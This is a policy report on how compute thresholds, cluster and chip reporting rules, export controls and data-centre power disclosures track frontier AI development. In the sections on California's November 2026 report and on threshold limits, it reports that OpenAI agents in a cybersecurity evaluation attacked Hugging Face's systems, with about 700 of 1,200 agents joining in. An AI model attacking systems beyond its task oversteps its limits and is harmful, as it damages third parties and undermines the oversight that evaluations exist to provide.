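| Abandoned runs | Probably not towards any released model, although starting a run planned to exceed 10^26 can make the company a frontier developer |
| Generating synthetic training data | Unclear in the states; yes in the EU |
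| Inference for customers | No |
| Internal agents doing research | No, unless they generate training data, which is unclear |

### How large each share is

Epoch AI has made the most detailed public estimates of this split, for OpenAI. In October 2025 it estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and training and $2 billion on inference. It took the totals from press reports about OpenAI's finances. It estimated the cost of the final training runs separately, from the likely number of chips and the length of each run, and concluded that the final runs of released models accounted for only a minority of the $5 billion. Most of the rest paid for experiments, other research and models that OpenAI didn't release.

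The estimate relies on leaked financial figures and guesses about chips, so it supports the general pattern better than any exact percentage. The pattern would hold even if the estimate were quite far off. At Heim and Koessler's rental price of $70 million for 10^26 operations, $5 billion would buy about 7 × 10^27 operations, enough for about 70 models at the states' threshold. OpenAI released far fewer models of that size in 2024. Even at three times that price, $5 billion would have paid for more than 20.

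According to Epoch AI's figures, research and training took up about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025, down from roughly 70 per cent of its spending the year before. The figures are not perfectly comparable, since one is a share of computing and the other a share of spending, but a fall would be expected as the company's products gained users. The ratio can change from year to year, so applying one year's ratio to a developer's capacity in the next is unreliable.

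Anthropic may divide its computing differently. Its October 2026 prospectus showed that most of its compute went to research and development, according to Tom's Hardware. The prospectus is a stronger source than leaked accounts because Anthropic is legally liable for what it tells investors. But research and development can include final training runs as well as experiments, abandoned models and internal agents. A regulator would need to separate these, even if an investor may not.

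The total is growing fast. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, Epoch AI) reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. It spent $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been growing about threefold a year.

At Heim and Koessler's price, training a model with 10^26 operations would cost about 0.7 per cent of what Anthropic spent in that quarter. Ten such models would cost $700 million, or 7 per cent, and 14 per cent if the true price were double. The comparison is rough because some of the money paid for things other than chip time, and an AI company's costs differ from the rental price. But it makes a surprising statement by an Anthropic co-founder in December easier to believe.

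### McCandlish's statement about Claude

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief architect, wrote on X in early December 2026 that people tend to overestimate the computing needed to train the company's models. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, and that many took far less. These included some that advanced the frontier of AI capability. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from a Chinese AI news outlet, describes the post in most detail. 财联社's *Anthropic：已就前沿模型发展节奏问题与OpenAI进行了交流* (2026), a brief report from a Chinese financial newswire, attributes the same claim to Anthropic as a company.

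If McCandlish is right, several of the most capable models in the world fell outside the definition of a frontier model in the laws written to cover them, which would be a serious problem for the threshold. But he gave no totals for individual models, did not name the ones below the threshold, and did not explain which operations he had counted. Nobody outside the company has verified the claim.

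The answer could depend on how compute is counted. Developers often release several models in succession by continuing to train the same one. If a company spends 5 × 10^25 operations on an original run and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, releases the result, and later spends another 4 × 10^25 on an improved version, the new training is only 4 × 10^25 operations. But the improved version's total under the state laws is 1.1 × 10^26, because they count the original run and later modifications together. 机器之心 paraphrases McCandlish as referring to the compute of a "single" training (单次训练), while 财联社 refers simply to the compute used to train the models. Neither Chinese paraphrase is enough to establish which total he meant. It is also unclear whether he counted the compute used to generate synthetic data, which matters most for a company that reportedly used an unreleased model to teach a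 released one.

The claim is still plausible, partly because Anthropic had said something similar before. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, published an article in 2025 that discussed Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a note that Willison quotes, Anthropic then told Mollick that the model would not count as a 10^26 model and had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. At Heim and Koessler's price, $30 million would buy about 4 × 10^25 operations, which is well below the states' line and above the EU's. Anthropic also told Mollick that future models would be much bigger, but most of the 2026 models may well have been bigger than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and still stayed below the states' line.

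A shortage of chips cannot explain the low totals. Analysts put Anthropic's capacity at about two gigawatts at the start of 2026, and H100s using that much power could perform 10^26 operations in a little over two days. The company evidently either had better uses for its computing power than very long training runs or found that it could get the abilities it wanted without them.

The state laws still apply to Anthropic. The word "most" in the statement implies that at least one of the year's models exceeded 10^26, and training one such model is enough to make a company a frontier developer. Anthropic also has far more than $500 million in revenue, so the heavier duties apply to it. But a developer has to publish a transparency report only for a frontier model, so the laws don't require one for models below the threshold. Anthropic publishes long system cards for its models anyway, but a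 developer can shorten or drop a voluntary document at any time.

European regulators are better able to check the claim, because a model trained with 3 × 10^25 or 9 × 10^25 operations is above the EU's threshold and the AI Office can ask for its computing records. But those records are confidential, so the AI Office could find that McCandlish was wrong without the public learning of it.

### What it means for the forecasts

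Few models met the compute threshold in California's law when it passed. In October, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts thought only a few exceeded 10^26 operations, counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The forecasts of about 30 models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030 therefore imply a steep rise.

McCandlish's statement gives some reason to doubt the earlier figure. Anthropic is one of the companies that forecasters would most expect to train models above the 10^26 threshold, and it released many models in 2026. If most of them stayed below the threshold, other companies would have to account for nearly all of the increase. However, the statement concerns only one developer, and the forecasts cover every company that trains large models, including some in China. Outsiders estimate that xAI has trained at least two models well above the threshold, Grok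 3 and Grok 4.

The forecast for 2030 is less vulnerable. Training compute for the largest models has been growing about fourfold a year, according to the figures EPRI uses. If a typical Claude model took only 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold, and Anthropic's runs grew fourfold a year from now on, its models would still cross the threshold after about 20 months. McCandlish would then have described a delay of a year or two, which might not change the 2030 total much.

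That assumption may be too simple, because a developer's newest model is not always its largest. Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, which it had released about six months earlier, although Epoch AI had no official totals for either model. GPT-5 was still the more capable model. Epoch AI's explanation was that OpenAI could gain more, and sooner, from additional reinforcement learning on a smaller model than from another very large pre-training run. It expected the dip in training compute to be temporary, since OpenAI would at some point have enough computing to increase both pre-training and reinforcement learning.

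A forecast that extrapolates the size of the largest runs will tend to miss choices like this. The number of models above a fixed compute threshold depends on how much computing companies have and how they divide it between one large run and many smaller ones. McCandlish's statement and the GPT-5 estimate both concern this division, which outsiders have found much harder to predict than the total.

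### Capability without a larger training run

In the GPT-5 case, two changes weaken the link between training compute and capability. Developers learn to train more efficiently, and they get more out of a model after pre-training.

Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result, so a fixed threshold loses some of its original meaning at any plausible rate of improvement. EPRI cites an estimate that the compute needed falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10^26 operations in late 2023 could be matched with about 3.7 × 10^24 in late 2026, which is below even the EU's threshold. President Biden's order introduced the 10^26 figure in October 2023, so on this estimate, a model with the level of ability that the figure then represented could now be trained without reaching the threshold in any law that uses it. The estimate is an average over past years for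 language models in general, and the compute needed for the most capable systems could fall more slowly or more quickly.

Governments were slow to respond to the second change, although they had some warning. At the start of 2025, Caputo (2025) observed in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that frontier AI laws around the world largely assumed that more advanced AI would come from larger pre-training runs. Companies were by then turning to methods such as reasoning at inference time, in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers. Giving a model ten times as long to think may let it solve harder problems without changing its training compute. Eight months later, California passed its law with a threshold based on training compute.

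Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* combines results from many tests into one index and finds that the best score has risen about 90 per cent faster since April 2024 than in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. The timing doesn't prove that these caused it, but it makes it hard to argue that capability over this period simply followed the size of pre-training runs.

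Pre-training still matters, which some critics of compute thresholds overlook. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, gives the company's own measurements of log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token on average (lower is better). GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while OpenAI's recent models score below 0.8. The scores hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but Zvi points out that they have been improving again since GPT-5.3, with a very large gain by GPT-6.2. He also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured it.

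The recovery gives only limited support to compute thresholds, because a fall in log-perplexity does not show that training compute rose. Better prediction can also come from better data or better methods. In a comment that Zvi quotes, Tenobrus preferred perplexity to compute as a measure for this reason, writing that much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Tenobrus works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, but was writing in a personal capacity. Perplexity also has weaknesses as a legal test, because it misses everything that happens after pre-training, and the scores depend on how each company divides text into tokens and which text it tests on.

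### Models and agents inside the company

Anthropic responded to OpenAI's disclosure two weeks later, on the same day as McCandlish's post. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's pre-training loss and capability scores going back to the first Claude model in 2023. According to 机器之心, the charts included three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model.

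The state laws count a model as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, but the charts apparently don't give the training compute for these models. If they exceeded that threshold, California and New York may already have received confidential summaries of the risks of using them internally, or will once New York's law takes effect. If they didn't, Anthropic has no duty under these laws to tell a state government that they exist. Kaplan's disclosure was voluntary, and it reached the public some months after the first of the three models.

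Internal models matter because they can be used to speed up AI research. METR spent several months inside Anthropic studying how far AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Zvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times as fast. AI's own contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the increase. Zvi adds that someone who looked only at released models could still have argued that the pace hadn't changed, but the acceleration became clear when internal models were included.

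METR's estimate has a wide range, and Anthropic redacted parts of the analysis, including the discussion of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't fully assess it. But if the estimate is even roughly right, the fastest-moving part of AI development uses computing that the model reports don't describe. A developer could move a tenth of its chips from serving customers to running research agents without changing any filing under the state laws.

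### California's November 2026 report

California has begun to consider the problem. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom asked four experts, Alondra Nelson, Rob Reich, Jason Goldman and Gillian Hadfield, to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. He released their report on 18 November. The governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), presents the proposals as next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight. They have no legal force unless the legislature acts on them, and it was not due to return until 7 December.

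McCandlish cited this report to support his point about compute, saying the panel had found that the 10^26 threshold kept incidents such as the Hugging Face breach outside the law's scope. In that July 2026 breach, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. If the panel did find this, it would be the strongest official criticism of the threshold so far.

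Press coverage of the report does not confirm the finding that the compute threshold excluded the Hugging Face breach. CalMatters, a Californian news organisation, lists the recommendations in some detail and Random Lengths News summarises the main ones, but neither mentions the threshold. That leaves McCandlish as the only source for the finding, and he works for a company that the recommendations would regulate.

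Such a breach might also escape the law because SB 53, which requires developers to report critical safety incidents, defines them narrowly. Losing control of a frontier model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if this happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A break-in that hurt nobody, by OpenAI's agents in a cybersecurity test, might not qualify, and lowering the compute threshold would not change that.

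The panel's recommendations on incidents fit this second explanation at least as well. According to CalMatters, the recommendations would expand the reporting of safety incidents to government agencies and cut the time limit for reporting critical ones from 15 days to 48 hours. California also has other ways to respond to a breach. Its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the week the report appeared, seeking to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its agents.

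The coverage describes duties that apply to companies at every stage of their work. Random Lengths News reports that the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, which would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, describes continuing oversight of "every major AI company", which is a narrower group. Neither account gives a revenue figure, a new compute threshold or any other test for deciding which companies are covered, so legislators would have to supply one. Testing during development would reach models like Anthropic's three internal ones if the law covered their developer.

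The panel's proposals that directly concern computing would require developers to disclose how much of it they use to automate AI development. Wiblin explains that California would also gain the power to cap that amount. The disclosure requirement would be the first state reporting duty to cover part of what reports on individual models leave out.

Any figure for the computing that AI agents use would need a careful definition, because an agent's own inference may be a small part of the total. Suppose a research agent uses 10^21 operations to plan an experiment and then starts a training run that uses 10^23. If only the agent's inference counts, the company would disclose about 1 per cent of the computing involved. If everything the agent starts counts as well, the figure could soon include most of the company's experiments, even those a human researcher had approved in advance. If companies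 chose different definitions, their figures would not be comparable, and a cap could be strict or meaningless depending on the definition.

### Thresholds as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds can fairly say that much of this criticism attacks a claim they never made. Heim and Koessler defended training compute only as a first filter and expected regulators to revise the threshold as technology changed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, similarly argues that regulators should update a threshold over time and combine it with other tests, such as evaluations of what a model can do. Neither work offers training compute as a measure of how much computing the industry has or what companies do with it.

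California's earlier expert group agreed that compute should not be the only measure. Its *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom had also commissioned, came out three months before he signed SB 53. According to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*, the report recommended adaptable thresholds and said regulators should also consider a model's capabilities, its level of risk and its effects after release, such as the number of commercial users. The legislature added a revenue test and an annual review, but kept training compute as the only test for whether a model is a frontier model.

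Compute reports are meant to filter models, so they do not have to measure data-centre power capacity, inference or how a company divides its chips. A government that wants this information should ask for it separately. Using the number of filings as an indicator of industry growth is a misuse of the reports.

Using training compute as a first filter also answers most of the complaint that it is imprecise. Selecting some harmless models is acceptable if the next step is cheap, and a short transparency report is cheap for a company that can pay for 10^26 operations. Later tests can then separate the dangerous models from the rest.

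A filter that misses dangerous models is much harder to defend, because those models never reach the later tests. McCandlish's statement matters because, if models at the frontier of capability were below the threshold in 2026, the threshold failed at the one task its supporters assigned to it. The failure may be limited to a few companies, and his figures may rest on a generous way of counting. But efficiency gains reduce the compute needed for a given capability at every company, so the number of missed models should grow unless someone changes the threshold.

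Heim and Koessler would answer that the threshold should be updated. The European Commission can do that itself, or designate a model that falls below the threshold, whereas California would need a new statute. The objection is therefore stronger against SB 53 than against compute thresholds in general.

Lowering the states' compute threshold would bring in more small developers, and avoiding that was the main argument for setting it high. The revenue test reduces the burden on them, since developers with $500 million or less in revenue would owe only the basic reports. California therefore has less reason than the EU to worry about burdening newcomers, though this doesn't settle whether a lower threshold would work better than a test based on the company.

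Updating the training-compute threshold would not address risks that depend on how a developer uses a finished model. The developer can choose how many copies to run, how long they work, and whether they have access to its own research code. METR counted about 1,200 agents in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face breach, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Running that many agents took a lot of inference compute but added nothing to the model's training compute.

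## Reporting rules for computing clusters and chips

The United States government once tried to collect information about both AI models and the machines that train them. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, told the Department of Commerce to require reports from companies developing very capable models and, separately, from anyone with a very large computing cluster. California, New York and Illinois later adopted the order's threshold for models but not its threshold for clusters.

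### The two duties in Executive Order 14110

The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose both duties (Federal Register, 2023). It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence.

Developers had to report on "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. The reports had to cover current and planned training, who held the model weights, how developers protected those weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour.

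Companies, individuals and other organisations that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. This would have included a cloud company that had never trained a model. The order did not require them to report electrical power, but the government could have learned much more about capacity from a cluster's location and computing power than it can from disclosures under any of the state laws.

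The order set interim thresholds that would apply until the department set its own. For models, the threshold was 10^26 operations in training, or 10^23 if the developer trained the model mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. A cluster qualified if it had a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second and its machines were in a single data centre, connected by networking of more than 100 gigabits per second.

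At 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster at the reporting threshold would reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations in about 29 days. Both thresholds were far above normal practice in 2023. The 25,000 or so A100 chips that probably trained GPT-4 had a combined maximum speed of about 7.8 × 10^18 operations per second, a thirteenth of the cluster threshold.

### The survey and the proposed rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that also runs export controls, began with a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. It sent the survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models, so an organisation with a large cluster but no models of its own may not have received one. BIS later called this a pilot survey in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers*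 (2024).

In September 2024, BIS proposed a permanent system of quarterly reports (Federal Register, 2024). The proposal kept the thresholds of 10^26 operations for models and 10^20 operations per second for clusters, but it raised the minimum networking speed for clusters to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that all the machines be in one data centre. BIS planned to cover biological models in a separate survey.

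The rule would have applied to American citizens and permanent residents, organisations set up under American law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. They would have had to email BIS if they were carrying out a reportable activity or planned to within six months. The reportable activities were conducting a training run above the threshold and "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster.

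Notices would have been due on the 15th of January, April, July and October. A notice on 15 April, for example, would have had to include everything planned up to 15 October. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them. It would have had 14 days to correct incomplete answers and seven days to answer any requests for clarification. A company with nothing further to report would have had to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters.

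The notice only had to identify the activity, so most of the useful information would have come from the answers to BIS's questions. The topics BIS had to ask about mostly concerned models: training plans, model weights and red-team results, plus a general category for other safety and national-security matters. The list did not mention the location and computing power of clusters, although the order specifically required them. BIS could have asked about them because the rule allowed questions on other topics, but a cluster owner reading the proposal would not have known which figures to keep.

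The public would not have seen the answers, because the Defense Production Act prohibits the government from publishing such information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence. BIS recognised that the data would be extremely sensitive and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. Outside researchers would still have needed satellite images and permits to estimate a site's size, even when the government had the exact figure.

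BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them technology companies with ample resources. The range was wide even though BIS had surveyed the industry less than eight months earlier. It expected the new respondents to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the reports. With 15 companies, this would be about 330 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one employee's time, which would be a very small expense for a company that could afford 100,000 AI chips.

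### Revocation

BIS accepted comments until 11 October 2024, which left it little time to finish the rule before the administration changed. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, marks the order as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

The proposed rule seems to have lapsed. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), based on a copy from that November, lists it as unfinished, and BIS does not appear to have finalized or formally withdrawn it since.

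The revocation removed the instruction to collect the reports but did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could give a similar instruction. Proposals to revive cluster reporting already exist.

### The cluster threshold in megawatts

A cluster needs about 100,000 H100s to reach 10^20 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At the earlier figure of 1.5 kilowatts of facility power per chip, it would need about 150 megawatts. Other reasonable allowances for servers and cooling give a range of 140 to 200 megawatts.

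The proposed rule settled some questions about how to count operations. It excluded the higher speeds that manufacturers advertise with sparsity, and it counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. However, it didn't specify a number format. In 8-bit arithmetic, 50,000 H100s using 75 megawatts would reach the threshold. The rule referred to a cluster's theoretical maximum "for AI training", which favours the 8-bit figure now that much training uses 8-bit numbers.

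Newer chips reduce the power further. The table uses the same assumptions about Abilene and Omaha as the earlier conversions.

| Chips | Number format | Number needed for 10^20 operations per second | Facility power |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16-bit | 100,000 | 150 MW |
| H100 | 8-bit | 50,000 | 75 MW |
| Blackwell (Abilene) | 16-bit | About 43,000 | 130 MW |
| Blackwell (Abilene) | 8-bit | 20,000 | 60 MW |
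| Google TPUs (Omaha, projected for 2028) | 8-bit | 50,000 H100-equivalents | 26 MW |

BIS's estimate that zero to 15 companies would have to report would be out of date if the rule were in force today. The 96 AI data centres in Epoch AI's worldwide database have an average facility power of about 204 megawatts. A few very large sites pull up that average, and some of the sites belong to companies the rule wouldn't cover. Even so, a threshold that few clusters met in 2023 would now cover many ordinary AI data centres. The number of companies reporting would rise more slowly than the number of clusters, because a few companies run many of the largest sites.

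BIS expected to raise its thresholds as technology advanced, which would keep the reports focused on the largest clusters. But a government that wanted to track national computing capacity would do better to keep the threshold fixed, so that more sites have to report.

### A multi-gigawatt campus under the proposed rule

Suppose the rule were in force and a company announced in January that it planned a two-gigawatt campus of eight 250-megawatt buildings. The first building would receive its chips on 1 July of the following year and the others would follow at six-month intervals, so the last would open about five years after the announcement. Each building would exceed the cluster threshold by itself, even with H100s in 16-bit arithmetic.

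If the duty applied only when the company acquired the chips, the announcement would not trigger a notice. The first building would appear in the notice due on 15 January of the following year, which covers plans up to 15 July. BIS would then learn about 250 megawatts, an eighth of the campus, a year after the company had announced all of it. It would learn about the second building six months later, and about the last one only shortly before it opened.

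The warning would be shorter if the first chips were due on 20 July, because they would fall just outside the January notice and first appear in April's, three months ahead. The rule therefore gave three to six months' warning of a plan a company had already made. It could give much less for a project as fast as xAI's 122-day Colossus build. If a company decided on such a project just after a quarterly deadline, it could be within about a month of finishing when its next notice was due.

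The proposal did not define "developing" a cluster. If the term included constructing the buildings, BIS might have received earlier notice, because a company would have had to report once it planned to break ground within six months, which could be a year or more before the chips arrived. BIS could then have asked about later phases in its follow-up questions. A company that had only announced a five-year plan, with no work due to begin in the next six months, would still not have had to report it.

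A notice would still have been more useful than a press release in one respect, because the company would have had a legal duty to file it. If an announced phase never appeared in the quarterly notices, that would have been a good sign that the company had delayed or dropped it.

#### Linked buildings

The networking condition determined whether several buildings counted as one cluster. The proposed rule required machines to be "transitively connected", meaning they could be linked through other machines. If fast connections join building A to building B and B to C, all three belong to the same cluster, even without a direct connection between A and C.

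Suppose three neighbouring buildings each have 60 megawatts of H100s, or 40,000 chips. Each building has a maximum speed of 4 × 10^19 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, which is below the threshold, but together they reach 1.2 × 10^20. The proposed rule would have covered them if their connections exceeded 300 gigabits per second. The order's interim test would have covered them only if they counted as a "single datacenter".

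Dropping the single-site condition was sensible because Google had already trained Gemini 1.5 across several metropolitan areas. But the rule referred to "data center networking" without saying whether this included long-distance links between cities. It also did not say whether to measure the speed of each connection or the combined speed of all connections between two buildings. Depending on the answers, a company with many sites could have one large cluster or many smaller ones.

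Without fast links, the three example buildings would be separate clusters and their owner would not have to report any of them. A company could avoid the rule this way, though it would lose the ability to train one model efficiently across all the buildings. The rule is therefore reasonable for finding places where someone could train a very large model, but poor for measuring total capacity, because inference doesn't need all the buildings to work on the same task. A company could put a gigawatt of H100s in ten unlinked buildings of 100 megawatts each and use them to serve a very large number of customers, or run many research agents, without having to report any of the buildings.

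The proposal also left unclear who would report a rented cluster. "Coming into possession" might include leasing one, or the duty might stay with the cloud company that owned the machines. This matters for OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their computing. If only owners filed, BIS would have had to ask them who was renting their clusters.

### Limits on exports and remote access

In its last weeks, the Biden administration also issued the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide system of limits on chip exports. The rule would have sorted countries into tiers and limited the total processing performance (TPP) of the AI chips that many of them could import. TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about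 16,000.

The H100 has the same score in 8-bit arithmetic, because it runs twice as fast on half as many bits. TPP therefore avoids the ambiguity that could change the 2024 proposal's threshold by a factor of two. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would have about 1.6 billion TPP in either format.

The government never used the system. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, after protests from industry and American allies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Business Today's *US withdraws proposed rule on global AI chip exports* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department sent a draft replacement for review in February 2026 but soon withdrew it without giving a reason. BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in November 2026 in an interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*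 (2026).

The November rule also introduced new controls, including one on remote access. Chinese companies could rent computing power from foreign data centres even when they couldn't buy the chips. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if they know it will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in, or with parent companies in, Macau or countries under an American arms embargo, including China. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation that this equals about 750 H100s. Those chips would need about 1.1 megawatts, less than 1 per cent of the power for a cluster at the 2024 proposal's threshold.

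This rule also counts "linked data centers" together, but it uses a different test from the 2024 proposal. Morrison Foerster explains that facilities are linked if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The rule sets no minimum connection speed, so two distant buildings that divide customers' requests between them could count as linked even if their connection was too slow for training. This test is better than the 2024 proposal's for measuring the capacity a company can use.

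The rule gives the government a detailed count of some exported chips. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, unless the buyer has its headquarters or parent company in the United States and the supplier files monthly reports. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), those reports must identify the companies involved and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. The government will therefore soon know about 10,000 chips that an American cloud company receives at its own data centre in Malaysia, but the rule doesn't require anyone to report 10,000 chips that the same company installs in Texas.

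The government also could not work out domestic capacity by subtracting exports from chip makers' total sales. The monthly reports cover only some shipments to five countries, and suppliers can send chips to many other countries without a licence. Even a complete export count would show only how many chips had stayed in the United States, not which sites had them or how many were still in warehouses.

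Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data-centre operators there would have to disclose both their imports of AI chips and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Officials could then check one figure against the other. For example, they could question a site that reported 50,000 H100s but drew only 10 megawatts, which is too little to run that many chips at full load.

### Identifying cloud customers

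Executive Order 14110 also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report when a foreign customer used their services to train a large AI model that someone could use for malicious cyber activity. The companies would have to identify the customer and disclose the training run. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would also have to verify their customers' identities and keep records such as names, addresses, means of payment and IP addresses.

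The Commerce Department's proposed customer-identification rules for cloud providers would have provided little information about capacity. They concerned the customer and the training run, so a cloud company would not have had to report how many chips it had left. The rules also excluded American customers, so Microsoft would not have had to file a report when it rented computing to OpenAI, however large the contract.

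The order's interim definition also meant that even foreign customers could easily fall outside the scheme. It covered a training run only if the run exceeded 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster that met the order's own test. A customer that rented a cluster half as fast as the threshold could reach 10^26 operations in about 58 days at 40 per cent utilisation without triggering a report.

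The November 2026 rule applies a similar idea to foreign data centres. A chip supplier must obtain records of a data centre's checks on its customers, including whether Chinese companies own or control those customers. If the data centre cannot provide enough information, the supplier must resolve the problem before shipping. The records could help an investigator trace who used a particular cluster, but most of them stay with the companies, and BIS does not receive them as a regular report on capacity.

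### Tracking the location of chips

The Chip Security Act (H.R. 3447) would require advanced AI chips sent abroad to have a mechanism for showing whether they had been diverted to a country such as China. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gave the Secretary of Commerce up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, including periodic audits or inventories at the approved destination.

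Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a smuggler could move chips before the auditors arrived. This is a good objection about smuggling, but it matters less for counting capacity, since an operator with 50,000 chips in use would find it expensive and disruptive to hide them for a day and usually has no reason to.

The bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026. The Senate had already included a version in its annual defence bill, according to Mondaq. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to attach the measure to the final bill, according to people familiar with the talks cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for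 more than half a century.

Nvidia and other chip companies had argued that tracking chips was untested and might not be technically feasible. That argument became harder to make when Nvidia announced, as Eastland reports, that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software can track chips' locations for government audits.

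If location tracking works, it could probably also help to count chips at American sites. An operator could give the government a list of the chips at each address, and the government could check a sample against the tracking data. Neither the bill nor Nvidia's announcement provides for this. The bill would cover a chip that Nvidia sells to a campus in Texas only if someone later sent it abroad.

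## Reporting rules for data-centre power

Governments already collect data-centre figures in megawatts, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI risk. Grid planners need to forecast electricity demand, and utility regulators want to keep the cost of new power lines off household bills. The resulting rules usually don't distinguish a building full of AI chips from one that stores bank records. They can still help check declared power capacity, because some require operators to tell a public body how much equipment they have installed.

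### California's reporting law

Governor Newsom signed seven data-centre bills on 21 September 2026, a year after vetoing similar legislation, according to the National Law Review. One of them, AB 1577, creates a reporting system for data centres with an electrical capacity of at least 10 megawatts. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its annual reports will cover both existing and new sites, according to Mondaq. Publicly owned facilities, publicly funded research facilities and some telecommunications sites are exempt.

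The owner or operator submits the first report to the city or county when applying for permission to build. The report must include estimates of the site's annual energy consumption, the electricity it will generate for itself and its noise. To compare the energy figure with a company's announcement, a local official would have to convert it to power. For example, 876 million kilowatt-hours a year, divided by the 8,760 hours in a year, is an average of 100 megawatts. According to Epoch AI, average consumption is typically 60 to 80 per cent of facility power, so the site's full capacity would be about 125 to 167 megawatts.

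Later reports go to the California Energy Commission, the state's energy planning agency. When a data centre first receives power, its operator must report its address, floor area, opening date and the peak capacity stated in its grid application. At least once a year after that, the operator must report the site's maximum load, energy consumption, PUE and installed IT capacity, broken down by month unless the commission decides otherwise. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1577* (2026), also requires information on fuel, batteries, refrigerants and on-site generation.

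Installed IT capacity is the most useful of these figures for tracking AI, because it shows how quickly an operator is filling a building, which satellite images can't show. Suppose an operator requested 300 megawatts from the grid, and its first annual report shows installed IT capacity rising from 40 megawatts in January to 120 in December. With a PUE of 1.25, the site would need about 150 megawatts of facility power by the end of the year, half the amount requested. The next report would show whether the operator had installed the rest of the equipment.

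The commission will publish these figures only as anonymised totals, so the public will not see them for individual sites. It must not release them in a way that reveals a particular data-centre customer's energy use. However, the act leaves other disclosure laws in force, even if they cover the same information, so legislators could later require operators to publish some of it. The act sets no deadline for the commission to start collecting reports and no penalty of its own for failing to file. The commission's first required assessment of data-centre demand will be in its 2029 energy policy report.

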